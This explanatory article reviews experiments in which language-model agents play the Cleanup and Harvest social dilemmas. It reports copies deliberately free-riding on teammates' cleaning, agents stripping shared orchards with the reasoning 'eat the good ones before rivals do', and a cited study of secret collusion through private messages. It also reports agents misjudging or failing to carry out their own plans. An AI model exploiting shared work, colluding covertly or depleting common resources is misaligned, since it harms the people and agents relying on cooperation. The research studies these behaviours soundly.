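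In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program whose behaviour can depend on its opponent's code. A program for Cleanup could similarly be written to follow a cleaning rota only if the other players' programs contained one too, but the paper's experiments used simpler games, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

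## Language models as players

Language models can also play Cleanup and Harvest themselves, choosing one agent's action at every step. Guo and colleagues tested eight models this way in *OpenSocialJax*, released in October 2026. Each agent decided for itself, whereas in the experiments with written programs one author decided what all ten agents did. As they gained experience of Cleanup, nearly all teams left the cleaning to fewer agents, and with four of the eight models, the teams also cleaned less in total and earned less. In Harvest, every team ran out of apples.

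### Five copies and their notes

In the main experiments, each team consisted of five copies of one model. At every step, each copy received a text description of the 11 by 11 cells in its view and replied with one action. According to its instructions, only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score.

A team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The river and the orchard reset after each trial, but the hidden rules stayed the same. Each copy kept a record of the rules it had discovered, summaries of earlier trials and a short list of lessons it wrote for itself.

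Cleaning is harder than in the ordinary game. Waste comes in three shades, and agents have to turn dark waste into medium and medium into light before they can clear it. Each stage needs a different tool, which an agent makes by picking up two simpler tools in the right order. Only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything, so agents have to find them by trial and error.

Little in this version of Cleanup discourages free-riding. Agents cannot fine one another, send messages or see one another's scores. Each agent knows its own letter, from A to E, and the step number, which is enough information to follow a rota. Copies of one model might have worked out the same rota separately, but they were not told in their instructions that the others were copies. Guo and colleagues do not describe any team that used a rota.

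Letting the agents talk would not necessarily have made the groups more equal. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), the equality score in Cleanup was 0.670 when two of the four agents could exchange private messages and 0.937 when none could.

Each model in *OpenSocialJax* played only three episodes of each game, with a different map and different rules each time, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The models also ran with different settings. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 used medium reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had reasoning switched off. The study did not include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

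### Faster cleaning by fewer agents

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, because its copies had learned some of the tools and knew the map. Teams of GPT-6 Sol ate their first apple after an average of 145 steps in the first trial and 74 steps in later ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average fell from 157 steps to 47.

The effective number of cleaners, which is 5 if all five agents clear equal amounts, fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning how to make the tools. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the most agents involved in cleaning. Guo and colleagues used total cleaning to tell whether the teams were specialising or free-riding.

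| Model | Total cleaning, trial 2 to trial 5 | Average return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | High throughout | Steady or rising | Specialisation |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Clearly lower | Lower | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Slightly lower | Lower | Unclear |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Higher | – | Slow learning of the tools |

The timing of cleaning matters as well as the total, because every trial starts with a fully polluted river and a team that does the same cleaning later has less time to eat. In later trials, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 cleared or lightened an average of 37 cells in the first 50 steps, compared with 21 for the next best models.

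An agent that specialised in cleaning could still eat apples. After the first trial, one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that its job was to clear the light waste the others left behind, and that it should move to the orchard late in the trial. It had eaten 20 apples that way. It also concluded that harvesting yielded more reward than extra cleaning, and similar reasoning led other models to stop cleaning.

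### Cleaning in stages

In this version of the game, the effective number of cleaners is based only on the tiles that each agent turns into clean water, so an agent that only lightens dark waste is wrongly counted as doing no cleaning.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with one agent's record. Agent B, a copy of GPT-6 Sol, cleared nothing in its first two trials, but the program logged what the agent saw the other four do.

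| What agent B saw | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells cleared | A 7, D 4 | D 12 |
| Cells lightened | A 4, C 2, E 1 | C 4, E 11 |
| Effective number, cleared cells only | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Effective number, cleared and lightened cells | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The work became concentrated in agent D if we count only cleared cells, but slightly more evenly spread if we also count preparation, because C and E were preparing the waste that D cleared. Agent B did not see everything, and this is only one team, but similar divisions of labour could explain part of the fall in the effective number elsewhere. They would not explain why total cleaning and returns fell in the GPT-6, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek teams, so the evidence of free-riding is stronger than the evidence about how many agents cleaned.

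Dividing the work by tool also has a drawback. In later trials, agents that knew two or three tools cleaned about 15.6 cells per 100 steps of tool-making and cleaning, compared with 9.3 for agents that knew only one. An agent with several tools can finish a cell alone, while an agent with one tool needs others to have done the earlier stages.

### How harvesters explained their success

Agent B's notes also show how a harvester can decide to leave the cleaning to others. It ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second, and recorded that C, D and E had treated the waste. It decided to harvest while they cleaned. By step 116 of the third trial, it had eaten six apples and could see no others, and the other four agents were all in the orchard too. It then set off to check the river.

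Another copy of GPT-6 Sol ate 12 apples in the first trial and 44 in the second, and noted that it had made this gain without clearing any waste. It attributed the gain to its decision to harvest, but its teammates had also already learned some of the tools by the second trial. In GPT-6 Sol's teams, apples appeared about 70 steps earlier in later trials, so a harvester would probably have eaten more even if it had changed nothing. To measure the effect of its own cleaning, an agent would have to compare two trials that differed only in whether it cleaned.

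Guo and colleagues suggest that agents overlook how much the team's cleaning contributes because they see only their own apples. The agents' notes only partly support this. Many harvesters knew that their apples depended on cleaning, and one copy of GPT-6 Luna wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". It understood the value of cleaning but left the work to others. Its mistake, if any, was expecting the others to keep cleaning, which was risky because all five agents were copies of the same model and were likely to reason the same way.

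Showing each agent the team's total might help an agent that underestimates the value of cleaning, but it gives a deliberate free-rider no reason to change.

The models did not always do the work they planned in their notes either. One copy of GLM-5.3-Flash planned to fetch a tool and clear a particular stretch of river in the third trial, but cleared nothing.

### Returns and equality

In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return and one of the lowest Gini coefficients, meaning that its copies' returns were among the most equal. GPT-6 Sol's copies divided their apples about as evenly but collected far fewer. The models with the lowest average returns also had the most unequal returns among their copies.

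Guo and colleagues caution that G is less reliable when agents eat few apples, so the inequality in the weakest teams is poor evidence that some copies were exploiting others. They also calculated G for each trial and then averaged the results, so the average does not show whether the same agents lost out in every trial.

Unlike a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup can give even a self-interested player a reason to cooperate, because nobody eats if nobody cleans. Results from simpler games, which might suggest that the strongest models cooperate least, may therefore not carry over to Cleanup. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, and *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

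### Every orchard stripped

The *OpenSocialJax* version of Harvest has six patches of apples in up to five colours. Each apple ripens in three visible stages before it rots. An apple is worth one point at the best stage for its colour and less at the other two, and agents have to discover which stage is best.

No team kept apples growing for a full trial. Teams of the GPT-6 and open-source models stripped the orchard early every time and did not improve with practice. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept apples growing much longer because they waited for patches to recover. After the first trial, one copy noted that it and another agent had eaten a patch bare by step 64, and set itself a rule never to take the last three apples.

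| Model | Points per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Other six models | 8.3 to 9.3 | 0.61 to 0.69 | About 14 |

The last column, the first figure divided by the second, shows that conservation accounts for the smaller part of Claude's lead. Its copies ate about 17% more apples than the other models' average, and each apple was worth about 29% more because they picked it at a better time. They did not know much more about the rules than the other models did. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each learned 76% of the payoffs, but Claude's took 72% of their apples at the best stage and DeepSeek's took only 37%.

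Claude's restraint also weakened with experience. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner after that. The players were all copies of the same model, and from the third trial on, nearly all of them concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

When Guo and colleagues gave copies of GPT-6 Luna selfish or cooperative instructions, the selfish copies in Harvest earned more than the cooperative ones, however many cooperators there were. Players therefore had a reason to defect both when others cooperated (greed) and when others defected (fear). An agent that cares about its own score should therefore be expected to hold back less as it learns to play Harvest better.

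The agents had a beam that sent its target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. They could have used it to protect a patch by force, as the learning agents did in the 2017 commons game. But the researchers do not report that any agent held a territory, and one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 noted that one or two hits had not stopped an agent that was stripping the patches.

### One cooperative model among four others

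In a further experiment, five different models each controlled one agent on the same maps as before. Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Sol.

In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any team of identical copies except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from being in a mixed team. Claude was exploitable in much the same way as the guilt-prone agents of 2018.

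Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the river, but judging by the notes, that agent had more help than this implies. On one map, Claude recorded that three of the other agents were lightening waste and that its own best role was to clear what they had prepared. Because the measure counts only cleared tiles, Claude gets all the credit for cells that two or three agents had worked on.

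Claude may have kept cleaning out of self-interest rather than altruism. Under its instructions, only its own apples counted. If the others would not clean enough, cleaning may have been its best remaining choice, just as swerving is for a player in Chicken whose opponent refuses to swerve.

In Harvest, the best response to greedy players is to be greedy too, and Claude became less restrained. It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving them to regrow, noting that other players took most of those it spared. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude cleaned for free-riders in Cleanup but overharvested alongside greedy players in Harvest, as a self-interested player would if it understood both games. The experiment shows that the same model can look generous or selfish depending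 on the game and its partners, but it does not establish Claude's motives.

### Small models trained for a shared reward

The models in *OpenSocialJax* could learn only through their notes. Mao and Perrault instead trained the weights of small language models and rewarded all seven agents for the team's total. Agents chose from a list of possible tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and a separate program carried out the movements.

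A count of cleaning actions can be misleading. Before training, and without the menu, the seven copies of one of these models used the cleaning beam on 95.8% of their steps but never turned to face the waste, and they ate no apples. By an index based on the number of cleaning actions, the work would have been almost perfectly shared.

After training with separate weights, the team ate an average of 93 apples per 150-step episode. In the run the researchers examined for roles, three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. These counts total about 175 apples, so they do not seem to describe an average episode. If the idle agent also ate nothing, G was 0.57.

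When all seven agents in Cleanup shared one set of trainable weights, the team averaged only 0.1 apples. Its reward sometimes jumped during training, when everyone happened to clean or eat at a useful moment, but it soon fell back. In Harvest, where agents do not need different jobs, shared weights did almost as well as separate ones, with 90 apples compared with 96. This supports the idea that sharing a network hinders specialisation in particular, although each comparison comes from a single training run.

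Separate weights alone were not enough. When agents had to write out each task and its location instead of choosing from the menu, they averaged 60 apples in Cleanup, and all seven ate. One agent usually ate more than the rest, but that agent changed from episode to episode.

In Harvest, training raised the number of apples from about 77 to 98 and had a much larger effect on how many patches survived. The untrained team had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team kept an average of 2.5 alive until the episode ended at step 400. About two agents harvested while the rest waited. Mao and Perrault do not report how the apples were divided, but if the same two agents ate all of them, G would be at least 0.71. The agents lost nothing by waiting, because they all received the same reward whoever ate the apple. Claude's copies had no guarantee of sharing in the reward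 when they left apples to regrow.
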